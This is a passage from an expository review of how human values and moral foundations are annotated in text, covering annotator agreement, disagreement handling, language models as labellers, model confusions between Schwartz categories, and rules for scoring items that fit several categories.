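Two researchers could agree about every text and still reach very different conclusions about how often people appeal to hedonism, depending on which category they put comfort in. Kiesel and colleagues list a comfortable life under personal security. ValueJudge's rules exclude comfort from hedonism unless enjoyment is the main goal, and do not mention it under security. In the Touché dataset, 18.3% of arguments have the label "have a comfortable life", while only 3.3% have "have pleasure", the sole value in the hedonism category. Counting comfort as hedonism would have raised that category's share to between 18% and 22% of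 arguments, depending on how many have both labels.

Wording also affects how consistently models apply a definition. Rakshit and colleagues used several versions of a prompt to ask a model which values its advice should encourage in 50 scenarios. Its answers matched the most common answer 92.2% of the time with textbook definitions and 97.5% with definitions that described what the advice would do. They kept the textbook definitions for their main experiments because they worried the other wording would bias the answers.

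### Measuring agreement between people

If two people label a text differently, at least one of them has departed from the intended rule, or the rule does not settle the case. Raw agreement is a poor measure of how often this happens, because people who guess will sometimes agree. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups. ValueNet's workers agreed 64.9% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 32.5%, close to the one third expected if three answers were equally common.

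Kappa's correction for chance agreement is larger when a label is rare. If two people each mark 5% of texts as hedonism at random, they will agree on about 90.5% of texts, mostly because both leave the label off. Two people who use the label equally often and agree on 95% of texts therefore have a kappa of only about 0.47. Most value categories are rare. Moral language is also rare on Reddit, so *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* reports both ordinary kappa and a version that adjusts for how common each label is.

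For the argument collections, the builders measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale and can be computed when some labels are missing. It was 0.49 for the Webis dataset and 0.41 for the arguments added later. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the effort of judging 54 values at once, and note that workers sometimes confused values despite the descriptions. Lack of training cannot be the only cause, because agreement was also low to moderate for the Twitter corpus, which had 23 trained annotators and only five foundations. Agreement there was weaker for authority, loyalty and purity, which *Learning Moral Diversity* attributes to their greater subjectivity.

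The two people who tested ValueJudge's rules agreed much more closely. On 240 texts, their Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for the full set of labels, including stance. For detecting values alone, Rakshit and colleagues report 0.75 in one place and 0.81 in another. The judge model reached about 0.62 against human labels, so it follows the rules less reliably than a second person would. Kappa varies with the texts and the number of labels, so these figures cannot be used to rank the datasets by quality. The rules probably helped, but agreement may also be higher because there were only two annotators and both helped calibrate the system. High agreement shows only that people can apply a rule in the same way. Annotators who all follow an instruction to ignore comfort will agree about comfort whether or not the instruction fits Schwartz's idea of hedonism.

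Annotators can also make the same mistake, and agreement among them would not reveal it. Kiesel and colleagues accepted only workers located in the United States, although some of the arguments came from Africa, China and India. They warn that such workers may misread values in texts from other cultures.

### What to do when annotators disagree

ValueNet had four workers label each scenario and kept only the scenarios on which at least three agreed. This makes the labels cleaner, but it probably removes many scenarios that fit a category only partly. ValueNet also has an "augmented" version, which adds back scenarios with less agreement and labels them "unrelated".

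Qiu and colleagues trained several language models on each version. One measure they used was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the texts that deserve a label and rarely applies it to others. For BERT, an early language model, the augmented data raised the score for "unrelated" from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered the score for "yes" from 0.51 to 0.41. When the vote was split, some workers had seen a connection, but models trained on the augmented labels learn that there was none.

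For the argument collections, a statistical method called MACE combined the three workers' answers, giving more weight to workers it estimated to be reliable. The builders then shortened by hand the lists for 48 Webis arguments with more than ten values, and an expert on human values reviewed 727 arguments in the Touché dataset on which workers disagreed. In the Reddit corpus, a post counts towards a label if at least half of its annotators chose that label.

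All these methods treat disagreement as noise around one correct answer. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) questions this in its guide for annotators of posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. According to the guide, an expression may be ambiguous because it fits more than one foundation or because a reader can't tell what moral point the writer intended. The guide recommends training annotators until they share an understanding of the categories, but warns against "fabricating agreement".

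More recent moral-foundations work keeps more of the disagreement among annotators, or at least records what might explain it. For *MFTCXplain* (2025), five trained graduate students wrote reasons for their labels and filled in questionnaires about their politics, religion, personality and moral values. *Learning Moral Diversity* reuses the old Twitter data to model the perspectives of individual annotators. Such a model can predict that one reader will see loyalty in a tweet and another will see authority. The evidence is limited because many pairs of annotators labelled few or none of the same tweets.

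### Models as annotators

Labelling texts by hand at this level of detail takes a lot of work. The 4,780 arguments added for the Touché dataset required 774,360 yes-or-no judgements. Yao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 do most of the labelling for FULCRA and used human annotators only for uncertain cases.

GPT-4 labelled each answer five times, using a different prompt each time:

- One prompt asked for all the relevant value items at once.
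- One divided the 58 items into two groups and handled them separately.
- One went through the items in sequence.
- One told the model to act as an expert in sociology and psychology.
- One presented the items in a different order, because models can favour items in certain positions.

The majority answer became the label for each category. Yao and colleagues then measured how far the five runs departed from it:

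θ = ⅕ × Σⱼ Σᵢ |vᵢ − vᵢⱼ|

Here vᵢ is the majority label for category i, and vᵢⱼ is the label from run j. If θ was above 0.8, three people with at least a master's degree in psychology revised the labels. A run that gives 0 where the majority gives +1 adds one to the sum. Four such differences across all five runs and ten categories make θ exactly 0.8, so the answer keeps GPT-4's labels, while a fifth raises θ to 1.0 and the three reviewers revise the labels.

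To test the method, three people and GPT-4 independently labelled 200 answers. GPT-4's repeated labels matched each other in up to 90% of cases when the prompt stayed the same and about 75% when it changed, which was at least as consistent as the human annotators. The three people then reviewed GPT-4's labels. All three accepted more than 85% where θ was below 0.8, compared with 75% where it was higher, so a higher θ does indicate harder cases. Seeing GPT-4's labels may have made the reviewers more likely to accept them, though. Yao and colleagues observed that people agreed with one another more when they started from GPT-4's labels.

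If GPT-4 misapplies a category in the same way under all five prompts, θ will be low, so no psychologist will check the result.

Using several models can reduce this risk. Kim and colleagues pooled older datasets, including ValueNet and the Touché arguments, and had seven language models relabel them. The models vote first on a broad category, then on a narrower one within it. A category is accepted if it gets at least five votes or leads by two, so a split of four, two and one is enough, but four against three is not. In close cases the models vote again with "neutral" as an extra option, and people decide any cases that remain unresolved.

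This gives each text at most one path through Schwartz's hierarchy. An argument that human workers had linked to three categories ends up with one, or is dropped as neutral. The relabelled data are more uniform, but they contain less information than the Touché labels about which texts belong to several categories.

Kim and colleagues also wanted to know how strongly a text expresses a value. The obvious method is to ask a judge model for a score from −10 to 10. When they tried this with several models, scores for the same text and value had opposite signs in 48% of cases. Some models, in other words, thought the text supported the value while others thought it opposed it. They had more success by asking which of two texts expresses the value more strongly, then estimating a strength θ for each text from many such comparisons. For a pair, the method (the Plackett–Luce model) assumes that:

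P(text a ranks above text b) = e^θₐ / (e^θₐ + e^θᵦ)

A text whose strength is one unit higher than another's should win about 73% of comparisons between them. Each category has its own ranking, so one text can have a score in several. Ranking texts this way reduced the rate of opposite signs between models to 29% and raised agreement with the signs in ValueNet from 82.5% to 86.8%. Models still disagree about the direction of many texts, and a dataset labelled by a single model would hide that disagreement.

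### Texts written for a category

Some categories rarely appear in existing texts. FULCRA's original questions came from safety tests and seldom touched on hedonism or stimulation, so Yao and colleagues generated about 6,000 more questions aimed at particular values.

Rakshit and colleagues generated almost their whole dataset. They began with 1,194 dilemmas from six existing collections and had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rewrite each one as a casual request for advice. They told it to write versions driven by different values without naming any value. In one version, meant to express universalism, a forecast of crop failure becomes a message from someone who thinks it wrong to stay quiet if many people could suffer.

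GPT-4o strongly favoured benevolence and security when it could choose the categories. A second round targeted the neglected categories and let the model answer "no" if a dilemma did not suit the category. The final 4,941 scenarios are still uneven, with 950 for benevolence and 222 for tradition. Two people checked whether 202 of the scenarios suited their intended values, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.53. The category in the generating prompt is therefore a fairly weak guide to the value a reader will find in the text.

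The prompt also defined hedonism differently from ValueJudge, as a focus on "comfort, enjoyment, or avoiding emotional/physical pain". The prompt shapes the user's request, and ValueJudge labels the reply. Because the definitions differ, a reply that meets a user's wish for comfort may get no hedonism label, even though the request was written to express hedonism.

Labelling can become circular when models both generate and label the text. A model may represent stimulation with a stereotype, such as a bored person who longs for adventure. A similar model can easily recognise that stereotype, so high agreement between them is weak evidence of how people express the value. FULCRA carries some of this risk because GPT-4 helped write questions, supplied some of the answers and produced most of the labels. Any systematic error in these labels can also spread to other models trained on them through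 a method called BaseAlign.

A related problem arises when Rakshit and colleagues use ValueJudge to improve answers, because the same judge guides the rewriting and gives the final score. Their system rewrites a reply until the judge finds more of the intended values in it. With GPT-4o, the match between intended and expressed values rose from 0.45 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that some of this gain may come from satisfying the judge's criteria, so they also showed people the original and rewritten replies, unlabelled, and asked which fitted the intended values better. Excluding ties, people chose the rewritten reply 65% of the time. The improvement is therefore partly real, but these preferences cannot show how much of the rise in the judge's score would remain under an independent evaluator.

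## Which categories do people and models confuse?

Agreement scores measure how often labels differ, but not which categories get mixed up. To study these mix-ups, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 21 language models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten categories, and asked which category each text expressed most clearly (*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*). One text, for example, says that people should study and gain knowledge independently, which counts as self-direction. Two people also labelled every text.

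### How two models chose the texts

The texts came from a pool of 70,649, mostly messages that were on sensitive topics or that an earlier project had marked as inappropriate. ValueLlama, a language model specialised in measuring values, labelled the pool. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, then relabelled 43,165 of the texts, with the option to answer "none". The researchers kept the 14,516 texts on which both models agreed, about a third of those relabelled. From these they took the 100 highest-scoring texts per category, with at most 60 from any one source. The category both models chose became the reference label, which counts as the correct answer.

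This procedure makes the set easier to classify than ordinary text. Two models are likely to disagree about a text that fits two categories, so the selection probably removed many such texts. The models agreed on only 19% of the texts that ValueLlama had labelled stimulation, 20% for self-direction and 23% for universalism, compared with 55% for tradition and 58% for power. These differences don't show in the final set because every category has 100 texts.

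The selection was also stricter for some categories than others. The security texts are the top 2% of 4,136 candidates, while the benevolence texts are the top 24% of 425. If both models made the same mistake, it was counted as the correct answer, which is one reason the human labels matter.

### How often people and models chose the reference label

Twelve annotators shared the work, with two labeling each text. They had a guide with definitions and examples and had to choose exactly one category per text. The two annotators chose the same category for 62.4% of texts (a kappa of 0.582). Both chose the reference label for 61.1% of texts, and at least one did for 95%.

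These figures imply that the annotators disagreed about 376 texts, and that one of them chose the reference label for 339 of those. They agreed on a label other than the reference for only 13 texts. The reference labels are therefore mostly defensible. But even though the texts were selected for clarity, at least one annotator chose a category other than the reference for 39% of them.

Each model ranked its three best categories for a text. One model gave a usable answer only 58% of the time, so the main analysis covers the other 20. Their first choice matched the reference label for 68.3% of texts, and the label was among their three choices for 89.2%. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, had a first choice that matched the label 85.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% for a single human annotator. Other models had chosen the reference labels, so this does not show that Gemma recognises values better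 than people do. But the models were given only the names of the categories, while the annotators also had definitions.

### Errors between neighbouring categories

Confusions between neighbouring categories on the value circle made up 50.9% of the models' errors. Some of these would occur even if the similarity between categories had no effect on a model's labels. For instance, a model that overuses the label "benevolence" will give it to some universalism texts by chance, and these will count as errors between neighbours.

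To allow for this, Chetvergov and colleagues shuffled each model's wrong answers among the texts that model had got wrong. Each shuffle kept the number of errors in each reference category and the number of times the model had wrongly used each label. Across 10,000 shuffles, an average of 24.4% of errors fell on a neighbouring category, less than half the real figure. Errors between opposite categories made up 6.4% of the real errors, compared with 10.8% in the shuffles.

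When a model wrongly chose a category next to the reference label on the circle, it ranked the reference label second or third 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for other errors.

### Two-way and one-way confusion

Confusion between stimulation and hedonism ran both ways. The models labelled 18.2% of stimulation texts as hedonism and 14.5% of hedonism texts as stimulation. Other errors ran almost entirely in one direction:

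- **Universalism and benevolence:** the models labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism.
- **Conformity and security:** they labelled 16.5% of conformity texts as security, and 1.9% the other way.
- **Tradition and conformity:** they labelled 13.7% of tradition texts as conformity, and 2.3% the other way.

Chetvergov and colleagues examined 62 texts on which at least half of the 20 models had made the same error. The table gives their explanation of each error. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not texts from the dataset.

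| Reference label → models' label | Texts | Shift in meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism → benevolence | 23 | Concern for everyone shrinks to care between individuals | "Every child should be able to see a doctor" becomes kindness to a sick child |
| Conformity → security | 11 | The safety that a rule brings replaces the rule | "Don't cross on red, it's the law" becomes avoiding an accident |
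| Security → power | 9 | Protective control looks like domination | "Guards should search every visitor" becomes control over visitors |
| Stimulation → hedonism | 9 | Pleasure hides the search for novelty | "I took up skydiving for the thrill" becomes having fun |
| Tradition → conformity | 8 | An inherited practice becomes obedience | "I go to church because my family always has" becomes doing what is expected |
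| Achievement → self-direction | 2 | Working independently hides the goal of succeeding | "I taught myself and came top in the exam" becomes studying alone |

Achievement and self-direction are not neighbours, but the value item "self-respect" also fits both.

### What the direction of an error suggests

Texts can be ordered from those that clearly express stimulation to those that clearly express hedonism. Confusion in both directions is consistent with a blurred boundary, because if the texts in the middle fit both categories equally well, labellers will sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. Strongly one-way error suggests a bias in the model. If the model puts the boundary in a different place from the annotators, it will mislabel every text between the two boundaries in the same direction.

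Averages over many models can hide this distinction. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of stimulation texts as hedonism. Each model is strongly biased toward one label, but averaged together they look like two-way confusion. These two results explain only part of the pattern. Without Granite, the models still labelled an average of about 16% of stimulation texts as hedonism, and without SOLAR, they labelled about 12% of hedonism texts as stimulation.

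Models may also make one-way errors simply because they take category names in their everyday sense, rather than because of a bias about values. In everyday English, "benevolence" can mean kindness to anyone, but Schwartz's category covers only the welfare of people one is close to. The instructions were in Russian, but the category names were in English and had no definitions. A model using the everyday meaning would label concern for strangers as benevolence and would seldom make the opposite error. In *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) found that revising a prompt in response to a model's errors reduced mistaken labels and improved agreement with experts, so at least some errors of this kind depend on the instructions.

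Errors in one direction distort category totals more than errors in both directions, because they don't cancel out. Universalism, for example, made up 10% of the reference labels but only 5.8% of the models' answers. Having several models vote, as Kim and colleagues did, can remove errors specific to one model, but not errors that most of the models share.

### Do people make the same errors?

The models did only slightly better on texts that people found clear, which suggests that ambiguous texts did not cause most of their errors. Their accuracy was 70.6% on the 611 texts for which both annotators had chosen the reference label, and the published figures imply that it was about 65% on the rest. The main confusions, including the two-way error between stimulation and hedonism, also remained on the 611 clear texts. This is good evidence that the one-way errors come from the models or their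 instructions rather than from unclear texts. It also weakens the blurred-boundary explanation of the two-way error.

Chetvergov and colleagues do not report counts of which categories the two annotators confused, and in which direction, so a direct comparison is not possible. *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026) is the closest substitute. It compares experts with GPT-4 on posts from VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. The posts were not selected for clarity.

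In the first task, three experts judged 200 posts for each category, considering only that category. In the second, three other experts labelled 1,000 posts with as many categories as they liked. The table shows how well the experts agreed in each task, and how well GPT-4's labels matched the experts' majority labels in the second task.

| Value category | Experts' kappa, one category at a time | Experts' kappa, any number of categories | GPT-4's F1 score in the second task |
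|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Tradition | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Hedonism | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Achievement | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Security | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Universalism | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Self-direction | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Power | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Stimulation | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Conformity | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Conformity was the hardest category for the experts in both tasks, so the models' errors with it may partly reflect a category that people also find unclear. Stimulation was also hard for the experts, but hedonism was among the easiest, which suggests that they didn't confuse the two equally in both directions. GPT-4 matched the experts poorly on hedonism even though the experts agreed well with one another, which points to a problem with the model.

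The results for universalism show how much the form of the question matters. In the first task, GPT-4 found universalism in every post where most experts did, but most experts had rejected the label for about four fifths of the posts GPT-4 gave it to. In the Russian recognition study, by contrast, the models used the label too rarely. The models, the texts and the question all differed between the two. A model may readily label a post as universalism and still choose benevolence when it has to pick one category.

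Milkova and Rudnev also found a mostly one-way error between distant parts of the circle. They looked for posts where GPT-4 had chosen none of the higher-order values that most experts saw. GPT-4 misclassified 9.9% of conservation posts and about 10% of self-transcendence posts as openness to change, but fewer than 2% of openness posts as either of the other two. The models in the Russian recognition study erred in the same direction, overstating openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understating conservation by 3.0.

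Some of the posts that GPT-4 moved were about health. The experts labelled "I really, really, really want to be healthy" as conservation, presumably because Schwartz's scheme places health under security, while GPT-4 seems to have treated it as self-improvement. That departs from the scheme, but it is not clearly a misreading of the post, because "healthy" is one of the unstable items on Schwartz's maps. GPT-4's errors with posts about exhaustion are harder to defend. The experts took these posts as attempts to hold on to some stability, and Milkova and Rudnev suggest that GPT-4 treated the struggle as a chance for personal growth.

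### Why people disagree with one another

People's own values affect which values they see in a text. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans rated from 0 to 6 how strongly posts from X, formerly Twitter, expressed each of the 19 narrower values. For eight of the values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how strongly people held the value predicted whether they saw it in a post. So an individual annotator, like a model, can have a one-way bias. These biases may partly cancel out across many annotators, but a single model can apply the same bias to a whole dataset.

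Agreement was low even though everyone had completed training and passed a short test. The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was 0.201, where 1 means they ranked the 19 values in the same order. This measure exaggerates the disagreement, because most ratings were 0 and a small change can move a value many places. The rating procedure may also have increased disagreement. People rated the narrower values only within broad groups they had already marked as present, so a disagreement about one group could set one person's ratings for several values to zero.

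All the annotators agreed that the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" strongly expressed concern for everyone's welfare and did not express tradition. They disagreed about humility, since only some took the post as a reminder to be humble about judging others. Across all posts, ratings differed most for humility and the two parts of benevolence, caring and dependability. By contrast, when the VKontakte experts could choose any number of categories, they agreed most on benevolence. People may find it easier to agree that a post expresses benevolence than to agree how strongly it does.

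GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of only 0.165 with an individual's. Epstein and colleagues raised this to 0.294 by fine-tuning the model on the average ratings for 600 posts on which people agreed relatively well. People agreed with the fine-tuned model more than with one another, much as they agree more with the average of a group than with a random member of it. Adding each person's answers to 25 calibration questions raised the correlation to 0.334, so some of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people rather than carelessness.

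Modelling individual annotators also helps with moral foundations. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, it improved F1 scores by 19.9% for authority, 11.4% for loyalty, 10.4% for care and 6.8% for fairness. The contrast between the foundations that bind groups (authority and loyalty) and those that protect individuals (care and fairness) is less clear than the authority and fairness results suggest, because loyalty and care improved by similar amounts.

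Other disagreements depend more on the text. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) uses the labels that individual workers gave the Touché arguments before the dataset's builders combined them. One argument for a multi-party system is that it "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One worker linked this to universalism, and another to achievement and personal security. The argument leaves open what the new ideas are good for, and each worker supplied a different answer. They were not disagreeing about the boundary between adjacent categories, because universalism is not next to achievement or personal security on the circle.

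Homayounirad and colleagues trained models to predict from an argument alone whether four annotators would disagree about a category. The best version had an F1 score of 0.80, against 0.51 for random guessing. Predicting each annotator's labels and then comparing the predictions scored at most 0.36, worse than guessing. A dataset builder could use the first method to find arguments that need more annotators.

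Expertise reduces disagreement but does not remove it. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis‑Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) recruited 66 annotators with research experience in values to label news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.55 for the ten categories and 0.49 for the 19 narrower values. Agreement on the ten categories ranged from 0.37 in the German team to 0.70 in the Greek team.

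In one case, annotators labelled a sentence about a plan to recruit more school bus drivers differently because they relied on different parts of it. One marked only the words about getting children to school and chose universalism. Another also marked an earlier clause about safety tests and chose societal security.

These alpha scores cover only passages that both annotators marked, so they leave out disagreement about whether a text expresses any value at all. That disagreement may be large. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports that only 30% of French and English sentences in the finished dataset have a value label, compared with 86% of Hebrew ones. Each language had its own texts and its own team, so the gap could come from writers who appeal to values more often or from annotators who find them more readily.

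## How should a value that fits several categories be counted?

Researchers who combine value items into category scores need a rule for items that fit more than one category. A common rule is to assign each item to exactly one category. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, use this rule in a dataset for measuring how pushing a model towards one value changes its other values.

### One item, one category

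The dataset has 264 short scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene, a language model wrote two actions for each of 56 value items, one that expresses the item and one that suppresses it, which makes 29,568 actions in all. The model under test responds to each action on a five-point scale. Chen and Shen convert the response to a number between −1 and 1 and reverse its sign if the action suppresses the item. They then average the items in each of Schwartz's ten categories:

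E(v) = (1/n) × Σ e(u)

Here e(u) is the score for item u, and n is the number of items in category v.

The six achievement items are successful, capable, ambitious, influential, intelligent and self-respect. Self-respect makes up a sixth of the achievement score, although it fell in the achievement region in only 36% of Schwartz's samples. The dataset also includes the other 11 unstable items from Schwartz's maps, four of which are among the nine benevolence items. A doubtful item matters more in a small category, because each item makes up more of the score. One hedonism item makes up half of the hedonism score, while "inner harmony" makes up a ninth of the universalism score.

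One of Chen and Shen's examples shows how the rule can mislead. A family is treated dismissively during a public health visit. At first the model explains its concerns and asks for clearer guidance. After an intervention suppresses self-respect, it accepts the response without objecting. The dataset's rule counts lower self-respect as lower achievement, but nothing in the scene concerns success or ambition. A reader could just as easily see a loss of independence, which belongs to self-direction, or a gain in conformity.

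To see how much the counting rule matters, suppose an intervention raises the self-respect score by 0.6, a little more than one step on the five-point scale, and changes no other score. The obvious second category for self-respect is self-direction, where Knoppen and Saris list it. In this dataset, self-direction has five items: creativity, curious, freedom, choosing own goals and independent.

| Where self-respect counts | Change in achievement | Change in self-direction | Correlation created by the scoring |
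|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement only | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-direction only | 0 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Half in each | +0.055 | +0.055 | 0.05 |
| Fully in both | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.17 |
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, self-respect counts as half an item in each category, so each score rises by 0.5 × 0.6 / 5.5.

The last column assumes that all 11 items vary independently and by the same amount, so the two categories have no real connection. If self-respect counts fully in both, it supplies a sixth of the variation in each score, and the scores correlate at about 0.17. Splitting the item between the categories reduces this artificial correlation but does not remove it.

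Counting one item in two categories is a serious problem for Chen and Shen's measure, the value alignment tax, because they calculate it from correlations between changes in the categories. Their system-wide scores for prompting range from 0.09 to 0.15. By their formula, these scores correspond to a typical correlation of only 0.03 to 0.05 between two categories, leaving out each category's correlation with itself. Counting one item twice could create a correlation several times stronger than that.

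### The case for a single category

Putting each item in only one category prevents these artificial correlations. If achievement and self-direction rise together, different items must have caused the two increases. This is a strong reason to keep the categories separate in a measure built on correlations. But if self-respect serves both goals, the self-direction score misses part of the change.

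Chen and Shen check their results by calculating the tax for each of the 56 items, adding up the items in each category, and comparing the resulting ranking with the original. But this check keeps every item in its original category, so it cannot reveal whether self-respect is in the wrong one. A more direct test would move the doubtful items to other categories and recalculate the results. If each of the 12 unstable items had one plausible alternative category, there would be 4,096 possible assignments. A computer could score all of them from the responses already collected.

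Assigning each text a single category is also simpler for annotators. In the Russian recognition study, they made one choice per text, while the Webis annotators answered 54 questions per argument. Results are easier to compare too, because category shares add up to 100% and each text has one reference label, so researchers can count how often a model mistakes security for power.

A dataset's questions can also fit several categories. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Re3Culture, a dataset that records the values of more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each question is assigned only its most relevant topic and subtopic, from 15 broad topics and more than 100 subtopics. A question about refusing a promotion to care for a parent would have to go under either work or family. This keeps the topics separate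 for analysis, but someone studying only the family questions would miss this one if it were filed under work.

### Where hedonism goes

The same problem arises when researchers group whole categories into the four higher-order values. The Russian recognition study has 100 texts for each of the ten categories. Chetvergov and colleagues place hedonism in openness to change and say this is a convention. The table shows how the shares would change under other conventions.

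| Where hedonism counts | Openness to change | Self-enhancement | Conservation | Self-transcendence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Self-enhancement | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Half in each | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Fully in both | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Nowhere | 22% | 22% | 33% | 22% |

Moving hedonism between openness to change and self-enhancement reverses which has the larger share, even though no text's label changes. Each share shifts by 10 percentage points, about twice the largest shift caused by the models' recognition errors. A reader comparing two studies could therefore mistake a difference in how they categorize hedonism for a difference in values.

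The convention also affects which errors look serious. Chetvergov and colleagues report that 55.5% of the models' 6,153 errors crossed a boundary between higher-order values. About 650 were confusions between stimulation and hedonism, which do not cross a boundary because both are in openness to change. If hedonism were in self-enhancement, those confusions would cross a boundary, and confusions of hedonism with achievement or power would not.

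The effect is large here because hedonism makes up a tenth of the texts. Hedonism is much rarer in the Touché dataset, so moving it would change the totals much less there.

Schwartz's maps somewhat support the usual convention, since hedonism was closer to openness to change in about two thirds of samples. That proportion does not measure how far hedonism belongs to each group, so it does not justify splitting each hedonism text two thirds to one third, which would give shares of 26.7% and 23.3%. If hedonism belonged entirely to openness to change in some populations and entirely to self-enhancement in the others, the split would be wrong in all of them. Similarly, self-respect's placement rate of 36% does not mean that it is 36% achievement.

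### Leaving out unstable items

One remedy, Schwartz's own, is to leave out the unstable items. Using the 45-item list by Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz would remove 11 of the 56 items in Chen and Shen's dataset and 5,808 of its 29,568 actions. Achievement would shrink from six items to four and benevolence from nine to five.

Leaving out unstable items would make the remaining scores easier to interpret, but each remaining item would count for more. A rise of 0.6 in "ambitious" would raise achievement by 0.15 instead of 0.10, so scores from the long and short lists would not be directly comparable. The dataset would also miss some changes, because if "self-respect" were left out, a model could stop objecting to dismissive treatment without that item affecting any score. Leaving items out therefore suits comparisons between groups better than searches for unwanted side effects, where the researcher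 may need to find a change in an unstable item.

### Using several labels

A dataset of texts can keep more information by allowing several labels, as the Webis and Touché collections do. Researchers then have to decide what to count. Suppose one argument has only the label achievement, while another has achievement, self-direction, security, conformity and tradition. There are at least three reasonable ways to calculate achievement's share:

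- **By text:** both arguments express achievement, so its share is 100%.
- **By label:** two of the six labels are achievement, so its share is 33%.
- **By divided text:** each argument has one point to divide among its labels, so achievement gets 1 + 0.2 points out of 2, or 60%.

Counting the arguments that carry each label shows how many appeal to achievement, for example, but the shares add up to more than 100%. Calculating each value's share of all labels gives arguments with many labels more influence. Splitting a single count among an argument's labels gives every argument equal influence, but a value then counts for less when it appears alongside others, even if the writer cares about it just as much.

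Giving a text several labels works well when it expresses more than one value, like the one about sailing round the world and still ringing a grandmother. It works less well for items whose meaning varies between cultures. "Healthy" may clearly express one value in one country and a different value in another, so giving it both labels everywhere would be wrong in both countries. Labelling such items separately for each country would work better, though it would make scores harder to compare.

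### Splitting and ranking labels

Another approach gives an item or text a degree of membership in each category. For example, a post might count as 70% achievement and 30% self-direction. This suits items near a boundary, because a small difference in meaning changes the scores only slightly instead of moving the whole item into another category.

The difficulty is choosing the weights. One option is to use the annotators' votes, so that a text gets equal weights if two annotators choose achievement and two choose self-direction. But this tie could mean either that all four annotators saw both values and had to choose one, or that two saw only achievement and the other two saw only self-direction. Equal weights describe the first case well, but in the second they hide a disagreement about what the text means.

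Ranked labels record an order without requiring exact weights. In the Russian recognition study, each model named its top three categories. When the first choice was wrong, the reference label came second or third 67.7% of the time. Chetvergov and colleagues suggest adding secondary labels where categories overlap. But their annotators chose only one category per text, so the study cannot show whether a model's second choice was a value that people also saw in the text or just its next guess.

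Requiring three labels can also force annotators to add ones that don't fit. Suppose a researcher gives a first choice three points, a second two and a third one. If a text plainly expresses only tradition, half the points would still go to other categories. Letting annotators stop after one label would avoid this.

The order may also depend on the situation. Yao, Hwang and colleagues asked participants in Re3Culture which values took priority in particular situations, because people can reach the same answer for different reasons. They found that general questionnaire profiles only weakly matched these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. Someone might put achievement ahead of self-direction in questions about work and do the reverse in questions about family. A fixed ranking of categories for each value item would not capture these changes.

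### Separate scores for each category

Researchers can score a text for each category independently, as Kim and colleagues do with their rankings of texts, instead of dividing it among the categories. This way, they don't have to assume that more of one value means less of another.

But scores for different values are not on a common scale. A text that scores 8 for achievement and 6 for self-direction ranks higher among the texts compared for achievement than among those compared for self-direction. It does not necessarily express achievement more strongly than self-direction. Separate scores therefore show how texts differ on one value, but they are less informative about which of two values has priority in a text, which makes them less useful for studying trade-offs.

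### Values with several parents

A hierarchy can place an item in several categories without copying or dividing it. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, represent values as a network in which broad concepts lead to narrower ones. Unlike in an ordinary tree, a concept can have more than one parent, provided that no path leads back to its starting point. In their example, "equal treatment" is a narrower version of both "social justice" and "equality".

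The lowest level of the network can contain conditions that a computer can check. Osman and d'Inverno describe an app through which people ask their neighbours for help. In one community, fairness meant not asking for more help than one gave. That definition did not suit a group supporting older people, who often needed help but could not give it, so fairness there meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The network can include both meanings, which makes it useful for items such as "healthy" whose meaning may differ between communities.

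Each concept also has an importance score between −1 and 1, and a parent's score is the average of its children's scores. If self-respect had both achievement and self-direction as parents, this rule would count it fully in both. A rise of 0.6 in its score would raise each category's score by 0.10, as in the earlier table, and create the same artificial correlation. Allowing several parents therefore records the overlap accurately but does not settle how to score it.

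Giving self-respect half weight in each category would conflict with one of Osman and d'Inverno's requirements, that a category's average stay the same if two of its children swap importance scores. With unequal weights, the average would change because a high score counts more on a full-weight child than on a half-weight one.

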